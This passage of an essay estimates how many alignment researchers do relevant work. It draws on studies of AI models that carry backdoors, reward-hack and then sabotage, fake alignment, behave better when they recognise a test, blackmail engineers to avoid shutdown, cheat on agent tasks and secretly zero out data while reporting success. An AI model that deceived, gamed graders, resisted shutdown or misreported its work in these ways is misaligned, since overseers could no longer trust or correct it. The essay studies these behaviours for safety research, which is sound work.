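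Safety training can correct a behaviour only if the model shows it during training and gets a worse score as a result. If no training prompt contains the cue, the model never writes the flawed code during training, so the training can't correct it. No matter how many polite conversations the chatbot team added to its training data, they would do almost nothing to reduce this kind of danger.

The usual objection is that Hubinger's team planted the behaviour and tied it to a specific cue. A tendency that arose by accident would probably be messier and appear in more situations, giving safety training more chances to correct it. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can miss a hidden behaviour, but not how often models have one. A much more capable system could also respond to a cue that developers can't safely include in training, such as a real chance to escape their control.

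### Misalignment that grew out of cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic answered part of this objection in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they let a model learn to cheat and watched what else changed:

1. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on documents that described them or by mentioning them in its prompt.
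2. They gave it reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training of Claude, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to end the program with a signal meaning "success" before any test could fail.
3. They measured its behaviour in other situations, where nobody had rewarded it for misconduct.

At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations. It pretended to be aligned, reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with fictional criminals. When researchers asked it to help write software to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

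After ordinary RLHF with chat-like prompts, the misaligned model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. This is evidence against giving chat-based harmlessness training a high r, since the more dangerous behaviour was in the tasks that this training didn't cover.

Three remedies worked better. One was to prevent the cheating, for example by penalising it. Another was to broaden the safety training beyond chat. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. With the right instruction, the model still cheated on over 99% of the tasks, but its other misalignment fell by 75–90%. This is probably because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to see itself as an AI that breaks rules.

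The results make some routine product work look more relevant. An engineer who fixes a faulty programming test may only want to stop the model from producing broken code for customers, but might also be removing a cause of sabotage. That engineer's r could be much higher than that of someone who filters rude jokes.

The setting was still partly artificial, because the researchers taught the model about the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work. They also knew what cheating looked like, whereas a far more capable model might find tricks that nobody recognises.

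### Removed or only hidden

Misbehaviour can also spread after much simpler training. Models that learn to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested several remedies in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They questioned the treated models in the usual way, then asked similar questions with a cue that resembled the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

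| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with good chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | Up to 8.7% on the questions reported |
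| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching purposes | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing good examples with bad ones mostly hid the problem. Someone who tested only with ordinary questions would have passed a model that gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the questions that contained a cue. The cue could be as innocent as a user feeling bored on a fishing trip, which was one of the triggers for the poisoned-recipe model.

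The third row is much more encouraging. Giving the model good examples after the bad ones seems to have removed most of the misalignment, even when the cue was present. The remaining 0.41% is still about ten times the rate without the cue, or about 4,100 misaligned answers per million such questions. Even so, a team that achieved this reduction would have made more than a superficial improvement to the model's behavior.

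Inoculation prompting didn't fully solve the problem either. Some models that Dubiński and colleagues trained with it misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt again, or even a harmless prompt that resembled it. The effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning. For GPT-4.1, using such examples reduced misaligned answers under the original prompt from 21.6% to 11.6% and eliminated them under the similar harmless prompts. The experiments were small and artificial, so the percentages are a poor guide to what happens in a company's own training.

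Other researchers have found misalignment easy to reverse. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) retrained two small misaligned models on the answers of an aligned "teacher" model. All three of its training methods restored the models' alignment to nearly the original level. The paper suggests that this may have been easier because the models had received extensive safety training before becoming misaligned. If so, the retraining may have brought back an earlier aligned state, which a superhuman system that had never been aligned would not have.

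The speed of such repairs can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in the length of the answers. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A product team could easily mistake a length effect for a real repair, which is one reason not to base its r on a single before-and-after test.

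### Training against covert behaviour

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tried to reduce covert actions by teaching two models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider written principles against them before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. On varied tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

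A thirtyfold drop in covert actions is impressive, and this behaviour matters for catastrophe. But the models also became more likely to remark in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When Schoen's team manipulated that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were in a test and more if they thought they weren't. Some of the drop was therefore probably due to test recognition. These results don't justify attributing the whole drop to test recognition, or assuming that the rate would be 0.4% in real use.

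*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a later collaboration between the two organisations, suggests how such a pattern could develop. It studied models that try to please whatever is grading them. In one example, a model told to give a random odd number answered 4 when a stray note in the prompt implied that a grader rewarded even numbers.

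To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that some other authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. They then calculated

grader gap = (use of the style when the grader wants it) − (use of the style when the other authority wants it)

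If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. In a check of the method, a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points in one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model.

The gap tended to grow over a run of reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable. The training also affected honesty. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. Whether a late version of the model kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed graders rewarded, honesty or finishing the task. This belief affected the early version much less.

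These versions of o3 hadn't yet received safety training, so the result doesn't show that released models are honest only to please a grader. But it does make r harder to estimate from test scores. Suppose two teams each cut lying on a test from 10% to 1%, one by making its model more honest and the other by teaching its model to recognize when it is being checked. The second team's work could be worthless once a model is powerful enough to ignore its graders.

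### Whether good character spreads

If cheating can spread to other kinds of misconduct, good behaviour might spread too. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) describes an attempt to make this happen, after the company found that earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the tendency came mainly from the pretrained model. The company's safety training had consisted overwhelmingly of chats without tools, which was enough for chatbots but not for agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such training to fall short for agents, since their inputs, actions and interactions differ from those in the short exchanges that most alignment training uses.

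Training the model on examples that closely resembled the tests reduced misalignment surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations were quite unlike the tests, where the AI itself faced the dilemma, so the model must have learned something fairly general.

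Another experiment used stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out its intended character. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, models that started out better aligned stayed better aligned than the others through later reinforcement learning.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but a model can do well on the test without behaving well in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after training on artificial scenarios that resembled the test, yet in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than later models. A team that trains directly on such a test therefore deserves a lower r than one whose training also improves behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic says that its audits can't yet rule out catastrophic action by Claude,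 and that its methods may not continue to work as models improve.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026) that good behaviour can spread between quite different subjects. They replaced 5% of a model's normal reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction, then compared it with a model that had received the same amount of training without this change. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests and significantly worse on only three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

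In another experiment, training the model only on conversations about health improved its scores on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. In one of these tests, the model could complete a programming task only by cheating, and its score for avoiding the cheat rose from 13.6% to 40%. It still cheated often, but the health conversations had taught it nothing about code.

A control experiment gave the most useful result for judging product-level work. The researchers used the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the beneficial traits. The model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits had improved its results on seven. So two people could work on the same product with the same data and deserve very different relevance weights because they reward different things.

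Suppose a company has 40 people training its models, and 30 of them reward helpfulness while 10 reward honesty and caution. With r = 0.02 for the first group, r = 0.3 for the second, and typical productivity, they add 0.6 + 3 = 3.6 to the effective headcount. Using r = 0.3 for all 40 would give 12, and using r = 0.02 would give 0.8.

Part of OpenAI's improvement may again come from the model recognizing that it is being tested. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products, well below the 9.1 points for the whole set. The gap could also arise because the tests cover different things, but Jagadeesh and colleagues don't rule out test recognition. The model also refused slightly more everyday requests, 2.7% instead of 1.5%. The method needs a grader that can tell whether an answer is truthful and cautious, which may be impossible when people can't understand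 the answer.

Good character can also fail when later training rewards the opposite. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small open model a constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, and tested it on tasks it could pass only by cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, the original model, which had no constitution, had a cheating rate of 38% on one set of these tests, up from 3%. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it in conversation didn't help.

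Some of the effect of the character training survived. On short writing tasks, unlike the programming tasks, these models still cheated only about half as often as the original. But on one set of programming tasks, AI monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating, apparently because the models cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's gains may have lasted because its later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour. They tested only one model, with 20 billion parameters. A larger model might resist cheating better, or it might find more convincing ways to justify it.

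If this result holds for larger models, the value of writing a model's constitution depends on the work of the people who find faults in its programming tasks. Giving each group a separate r hides this dependence. Unreliable rewards could make an otherwise valuable constitution worth very little.

### How much released models cheat

Companies now release models that differ greatly in their tendency to cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished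 without reporting the deletion.

Here are seven of the results. Those for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tests.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
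| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but rates vary widely among Google's models, so the developer alone doesn't explain the differences.

Greater capability doesn't seem to make models cheat less. In an earlier study, the UK AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). CyberScoop adds that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers attributed it to training and alignment techniques. If they are right, much of the spread in Gray Swan's results reflects developers' choices, and the people who made the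 better choices achieved something that greater capability alone wouldn't have.

How much this raises their r depends on what cheating on ordinary tasks indicates. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake will cause worse trouble when the stakes are higher. The Anthropic study of reward hacking partly supports this, since cheating there led to sabotage. But inoculation prompting nearly eliminated the link between cheating and sabotage, so a model that cheats often could be less dangerous than it looks.

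A low cheating rate can also be misleading. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so companies can't easily train on them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. The rate includes only the cheating that Gray Swan can identify, which might be a small part of a superhuman agent's cheating.

An agent that is honest when it works alone may cheat when it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated on their own usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if the cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents cheated. On new problems with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with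 32% if they hadn't.

Companies increasingly use agents in teams, so this is a practical limit on what solo tests can establish. It is also a relevant problem for product teams to work on, because someone who makes a group of agents resist a bad example might be learning how to prevent collusion among stronger ones. However, very capable agents could coordinate without any visible example.

New scenarios continue to reveal new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the progress on the old blackmail test but describes other misconduct in simulated workplaces. In one case, an agent that disapproved of an experiment secretly replaced the key data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded, admitting this only when a colleague asked direct questions. Most of the models tested never covertly sabotaged this experiment. The researchers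 had searched for failures and adapted their scenarios to particular models, so they warn against using the failure rates to rank models.

The same weakness has affected real safety decisions. Anthropic found that its pre-release testing had given no warning of serious misalignment that later surfaced in real incidents. Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated parts of those incidents, and more alignment training reduced one of the underlying faults. These improvements are a reason to give the people doing this training a substantial r for work on current models, even though their tests may again miss the most important failure in a stronger model.

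## How beliefs about the difficulty of alignment change the count

Tests on current models don't show how much harder alignment will be for a superintelligent system. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a scale of five possible difficulty levels from Chris Olah of Anthropic: trivial, as hard as the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, as hard as P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It stands for problems where extra money and staff help less because progress depends on a new idea.

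The difficulty of alignment affects which work helps, and therefore every group's relevance weight, r. It also affects how much work the problem takes, and therefore whether a given effective headcount is anywhere near enough.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes which research would matter in different scenarios. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. In the easier intermediate scenarios, researchers can make a lot of progress by refining Constitutional AI, which trains a model using an AI's judgments of how well its answers follow written principles. If the problem is somewhat harder, mechanistic interpretability seems the most promising approach. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system more capable than people, so researchers can help most by collecting convincing evidence of this and helping to stop anyone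 from building one.

### The same 600 people in three scenarios

Suppose the field has 600 technical FTEs (about McAleese's total), all equally productive. The split between kinds of work and the weights below are invented. "Easy" means that current methods are enough if people apply them carefully. "Middling" means that alignment takes a large research effort to extend those methods. In the last column, alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough.

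| Kind of work | FTEs | r if easy | r if middling | r if it needs a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 150 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Evaluations | 150 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Training and oversight methods | 150 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Theory | 50 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Effective headcount | | 455 | 265 | about 36 |

The total falls by a factor of almost 13, even though everyone has the same job in each scenario. The theorists contribute 15, 30 and 25 in the three scenarios, so they explain very little of the change. The other 550 people contribute 440 if alignment is easy and about 10 if it needs a breakthrough. People who disagree about the size of the field therefore mostly disagree about how much to count those 550.

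Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point about a single company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches, and that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problems are much harder than that.

The last column gives evaluations an r of 0 because they wouldn't produce the missing idea, but evaluators might show that the idea is missing and persuade governments to stop. This is roughly the job that Anthropic's document describes for researchers in a pessimistic scenario. If that possibility is worth an r of 0.3, the 150 evaluators add 45 to the effective headcount, raising it from 36 to 81. The low count therefore depends on excluding people who help prevent a catastrophe without helping to align AI, and if alignment is impossible, they are the only people who count.

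Few people are certain of one scenario, and even a confident pessimist should get a total well above 36. For example, someone who gives the breakthrough scenario 80%, the middling one 15% and the easy one 5% gets about 91 by averaging the three totals with those weights.

A high total is also less reassuring or impressive than it looks. According to Anthropic's document, the company's safety work matters much less in an optimistic scenario, because a catastrophe is unlikely anyway. The 455 researchers in the easy column do highly relevant work, but fewer of them might have solved the problem. *Ten levels of AI alignment difficulty* treats research as a process of dealing with progressively harder scenarios. On that view, a project is worth most in the scenarios where people would fail without it and succeed with it.

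### How much work the problem might take

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a post from March 2026, tries to express Olah's scale in person-years. Its author got rough estimates from Claude and ChatGPT, then compared how far each field had progressed after a similar amount of work.

- Steam-engine safety took 15,000–30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900. This leaves out the work of making the engines powerful or efficient.
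- Rocketry took 3.3–3.7 million person-years from the first theory in 1903 to the end of the Apollo programme. This covers all the engineering, because the author found it hard to separate out the safety work.
- Alignment had taken 3,600–27,000 person-years since 2001, when Yudkowsky published an early design for friendly AI.

The alignment range is so wide because the chatbots' estimates differed. Starting from McAleese's data, Claude estimated up to about 12,600 person-years, while ChatGPT estimated up to 26,000 after looking for other sources. The author couldn't find a clear reason for the difference, so used the lowest and highest of all the estimates and added some work on the theory of how neural networks learn. The low end is easier to believe as a count of people at dedicated organisations, because a field that grew by 21% a year until it reached 600 FTEs would have accumulated between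 3,000 and 3,500 person-years.

Steam-engine safety had taken about 3,600 person-years of work by around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves, understood most of thermodynamics, and had begun regular boiler inspections. After 27,000 person-years, they had more or less finished. The author thinks few people in alignment would claim to be that far along. Rocketry had only produced the V-2 missile after 3,600 person-years, and after 27,000 it had produced an American successor that flew 200 miles and crashed. The author thought alignment was somewhat further along than rocketry had been, so they placed its difficulty between that of steam engines and Apollo and guessed that people had done 10–20% of the work.

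That guess is compatible with very different totals. The whole job takes 18,000 person-years if 3,600 are 20% of it, which is within the range for steam engines, but 270,000 if 27,000 are 10% of it. People also disagree about the 10–20%. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thought Anthropic was no more than a millionth of the way to giving Claude humane preferences, though the commenter had a much more demanding goal in mind, an AI whose values would still agree with humanity's after both had developed as far as they could.

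Boiler inspectors account for 10,000–20,000 of the person-years in the steam-engine figure, and the scientists who worked out thermodynamics for only 500–1,200, or 3–4%. If alignment resembles steam-engine safety, most of the labour will be routine checking, and a count that leaves out people who test and repair products will leave out most of the field. Theory would still matter, since engineers could not have made boilers properly safe without most of thermodynamics. A weakness of person-years as a unit is that a year of an inspector's work counts the same as a year of work by Sadi Carnot, one of the founders of thermodynamics.

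P versus NP doesn't fit on a scale of effort because very few people are able or willing to work on it, so a government can't speed it up by hiring 400,000 engineers. By the post's estimate, mathematicians had spent only 3,000–6,000 person-years on it. The author's admittedly arbitrary guess for a full solution is 6,000–60,000 person-years, which is about as much work as steam-engine safety took and far less than Apollo.

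The author accepts that if alignment needs a breakthrough of this kind, much of the work so far was probably a waste of time, or at best a broad preliminary exploration. By the weights in the table above, 10,000 person-years of past work would then count as about 600, compared with about 7,600 if alignment is easy.

The next table combines the two effects, which gives some odd results. It uses round numbers based on the post's estimates of the remaining work, treated as effective person-years. The last column assumes the effective headcount grows by 21% a year, as McAleese's technical FTEs did.

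| Difficulty | Effective headcount now | Effective person-years needed | Years at present size | Years with 21% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 455 | 20,000 | 44 | 12 |
| Apollo | 265 | 3.5 million | about 13,000 | 41 |
| P versus NP | 36 | 20,000 | about 560 | 25 |

The field is largest relative to the job if alignment is like steam-engine safety. If alignment is like P versus NP, the effective headcount is much smaller than if it is like Apollo, but the field could still be closer to finishing because the job is so much smaller. These comparisons depend on the field continuing to grow in the right places. An Apollo-sized effort would end with over a million people in the field. The P versus NP scenario would require the number of theorists to multiply, although McAleese's figures show agent foundations shrinking. A breakthrough also doesn't arrive after a fixed number of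 person-years, so the 25-year figure is the least trustworthy in the table.

The author doubts that alignment needs a breakthrough. In most fields, safety work means painstakingly adding precautions and patching holes until the result is safe enough, and the author expects alignment to look more like aviation safety than like cryptography. They accept that alignment may be missing a body of theory as essential to it as aerodynamics was to aviation safety.

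They also question whether people need cleverer methods to motivate a cleverer mind, using themselves as an example. They understand that evolution gave them drives such as love for a partner and child, and they follow those drives happily. But the same example supports Soares. They considered becoming a sperm donor to spread their genes and never got round to it. They describe themselves as strongly aligned to the drives and only weakly aligned to evolutionary fitness, which is the kind of gap Soares expects between what training rewards and what developers want.

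### Whether researchers have met the hard part yet

Hubinger thinks it very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme. He doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could come close. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he would rate alignment as no harder than the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed at that part. He argues that the reasons people had for expecting worse trouble don't apply yet.

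One reason is that people will have to supervise systems smarter than themselves, whereas so far they can still check a model's work by reading it. The other is that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons. At the beginning of 2024 Hubinger listed three ways this could become a catastrophic problem, and in November 2025 he went back over them:

| Source of the problem | His probability in 2024 | What he thought in late 2025 |
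|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | Less likely, now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to spot |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks creates an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Hardly tested, because companies had done little of this training |

Most of the good news is about the possibility he had worried about least. He expects the second problem to get harder too, because training could start to reward stronger models for imitating a superintelligence, including a misaligned one that hides its aims.

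In *Alignment is not solved*, written two months later, Jan Leike was more optimistic. His best evidence was an automated audit. One AI puts the model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and another AI judges the model's response. Anthropic's models improved steadily on this measure between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did as well as Anthropic's best. Leike also addressed the worry that models behaved well only because they recognised the test. When his team removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and better behaved.

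Leike and Hubinger agree more than their tone suggests. Both think current models are fairly well aligned, and both say that nobody has yet had to supervise a superhuman one. Leike is optimistic partly because he plans to leave the alignment of superintelligence to a trustworthy automated researcher. Hubinger supports that plan but expects the hard problems to arrive while the research still needs a lot of human work. They disagree more about how much people have to do than about which work is relevant.

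Hubinger's list of useful research includes interpretability, scalable oversight, model organisms, character training, control and the study of how training generalises, but doesn't mention agent foundations. Many of the 450 people in the example's interpretability, evaluation and training groups could be working on something on the list. So someone can think alignment is as hard as the Moon landing and still get a count much nearer to 265 than to 36.

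Later results in 2026 support the optimistic view of measurable failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models more than four times larger. But these failures all have public benchmarks, so they are the kind that Hubinger already expected developers to handle.

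Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and he doesn't expect one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that the ability to check whether an alignment method has worked is arguably even more important than the method itself. On this view, evaluations and monitoring deserve a high r because the theory is missing, whereas evaluations get zero in the breakthrough column.

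Some researchers have changed their minds a lot. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Someone who moved that far along Olah's scale could multiply their estimate of the effective headcount several times, even if nobody joined the field.

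Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who compared alignment to learning from fallen bridges, quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In comments on Hubinger's post, he said that Anthropic was doing a great job and everyone else should do something different. But he also said the world would be in terrible shape if all the researchers quit. So r can be high for current researchers even if the next recruit adds almost nothing. Hubinger agreed that current investment was working for current models, but said the problem would probably get substantially harder.

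Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the risk from misalignment depends a lot on how hard people try to reduce it. He told Transformer that even the basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though much would break down once models were far beyond human level. He has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk down to 7%. If he is right, alignment is of middling difficulty, and extra researchers can help.

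### When a low count becomes an argument for alarm

People often cite a low count as a reason to worry. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner goes from 300 researchers, few of them working on the core difficulties, to the conclusion "We're not on track." This sort of argument can turn into a circle:

1. Alignment needs a breakthrough.
2. Almost all current research is therefore irrelevant.
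3. Only about 36 of the 600 researchers therefore count.
4. With so few people on the problem, alignment must be in serious trouble.

If the first claim is true, the conclusion may well be true too. But the figure of 36 can't be evidence for the first claim, because that claim was used to reduce the count from 600 to 36. The 600 people have the same jobs in all three scenarios, so counting them doesn't show which scenario is real. Someone who becomes more worried because alignment is hard, and then more worried again on hearing that only a few dozen people "really" work on it, may be counting the same belief twice.

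A commenter on Hubinger's post asked what evidence made him doubt that alignment was as hard as P versus NP. The commenter thought it was probably much harder, and gave as the main reason that "alignment is very very difficult". An optimist can argue just as circularly by assuming that current methods will scale, counting everyone who works on them, and taking comfort from the large total.

Soares mostly avoids this circular reasoning. In *A central AI alignment problem* he says it is "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because alignment is extraordinarily difficult technically. He gets his low count by asking whether each research plan would help with the sharp left turn, so the count depends on a claim about what kind of problem alignment is. A modest amount of well-aimed work might still be enough. This is a better argument, but most of his reasons for excluding people disappear if abilities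 and alignment turn out to improve together.

Agreement among critics adds less support than one might expect. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, another post from 2026, says that most technical safety work makes no progress on the hard part of the problem and that this is a common feeling, but that there is less agreement about what the hard part is. Its own answer, given in the title, is making reinforcement learning robust. Someone who accepted that answer would give a high r to many of the 150 people working on training methods, whom the breakthrough column counts as three researchers in total.

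What survives is a conditional claim: if alignment needs a breakthrough, very few people are trying to find it. This rests on how researchers are spread across the field, which anyone can check without first deciding how hard alignment is. It can also justify action by someone who thinks a breakthrough probably isn't necessary. Suppose ten of the 150 evaluators move to theory and are just as productive there:

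- If alignment is easy, the effective headcount falls by 5, from 455 to 450.
- If it is middling, it rises by 2, from 265 to 267.
- If it needs a breakthrough, it rises by 5, from about 36 to about 41.

Moving the ten people to theory would reduce the field's effective work by about 1% in the easy scenario, where the loss matters least, and increase it by 14% in the breakthrough scenario, where effective work is scarcest. A funder could find this attractive without believing the count of 36. But the ten would have to be good at theory. If they were only a fifth as productive there, the gain in the breakthrough scenario would shrink from 5 to 1, and the loss in the easy scenario would grow from 5 to more than 7.

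## How differences between researchers, and AI labour, change the count

Moving ten evaluators into theory helps only if they are good at theory. In the formula for effective headcount, this ability is the productivity term, q. In most of the examples so far, q is 1 for everyone, but researchers actually differ a great deal, and AI agents now do some of the work too.

### How unequal researchers are

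In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two and one with ten. If a field followed this rule exactly and nobody wrote more than 100 papers, about 6% of authors would have ten or more, and they would write 45% of all the papers. On the same pattern, about 35 of McAleese's 600 technical FTEs would do nearly half the work. A few dozen people could therefore do much of the useful research in AI safety simply because output is uneven, as it is in chemistry, regardless of how much of the field's work is relevant.

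Paper counts are a crude measure of how much researchers contribute. Many of Lotka's one-paper authors probably left science soon afterwards, so output is likely to be less unequal among people who hold the same full-time job than in his data. But citations are usually more concentrated than papers.

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested an explanation in 1957. He listed eight abilities a scientist needs to publish a good paper, including finding a good problem, making progress on it, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. He supposed that these abilities multiply, so that someone 50% better at all eight would produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). Being hopeless at one would cut a scientist's output to almost nothing, however good they were at the rest.

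Luck matters too. Roberta Sinatra and her colleagues found in 2016 that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. A funder who picks people by their best result so far is therefore partly rewarding luck, and will tend to overestimate their q.

### Finding and supervising talent

Most newcomers to technical AI safety come through research fellowships, many of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Together, the fellowships will probably produce 2,000–2,500 fellows in 2026, several times the number of FTEs on McAleese's technical list. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, but the proportion may well be lower for short or remote programmes.

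A highly selective programme can still reject many of the best applicants, because even good assessments correlate only moderately with later performance. If the correlation is 0.5 and both scores and performance follow a bell curve, a programme that takes the top 3% by score will turn away about four in five of the applicants who would have performed in the top 3%. If research productivity is roughly as unequal as in Lotka's figures, the programme loses a lot of research by rejecting them.

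Experienced people are scarcer than beginners. Organisations look for recruits who can work independently because they have so few senior researchers to supervise them. Research managers are especially hard to find, although a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. Information security specialists and people who understand both the technology and policy are also in demand. If each new fellow needed a fifth of a supervisor's time, 2,000 fellows would need 400 FTEs of supervision, which is two-thirds of McAleese's count for the technical field.

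Good colleagues also raise other people's output. Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues found in 2010 that when an eminent life scientist died unexpectedly, the quality-adjusted output of the scientist's co-authors fell by 5–8% and stayed down. Part of a senior researcher's contribution therefore appears under other people's names, and a headcount that gives each person a separate q does not capture it.

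A person's q also depends on the job. If Wentworth is right that the hard problems take someone at roughly the level of a postdoctoral physicist, most new fellows have a q near zero on those problems, though it may be higher on other work. Access to computing power matters too. An engineer with a promising training method may achieve very little at a university that lacks the chips to test it and a lot at a company that has them, while a theorist would do about equally well at either.

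### When adding people up misleads

The formula for effective headcount adds groups together, which is right when more of one can make up for less of another, as with debate and amplification. It is wrong for complements such as robustness and alignment, because each is of little use without the other.

Suppose preventing a catastrophe takes both experiments and a theory of what to measure, and that 300 people do experiments while 10 do theory. One simple way to represent this is to take the square root of the product:

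output = √(300 × 10) ≈ 55

With 155 people on each part, the output would be 155. The 310 people in the lopsided field therefore achieve only as much as 110 people would if half of them worked on each part. Here is the same field under two other assumptions, scaled so that an even split always gives 155:

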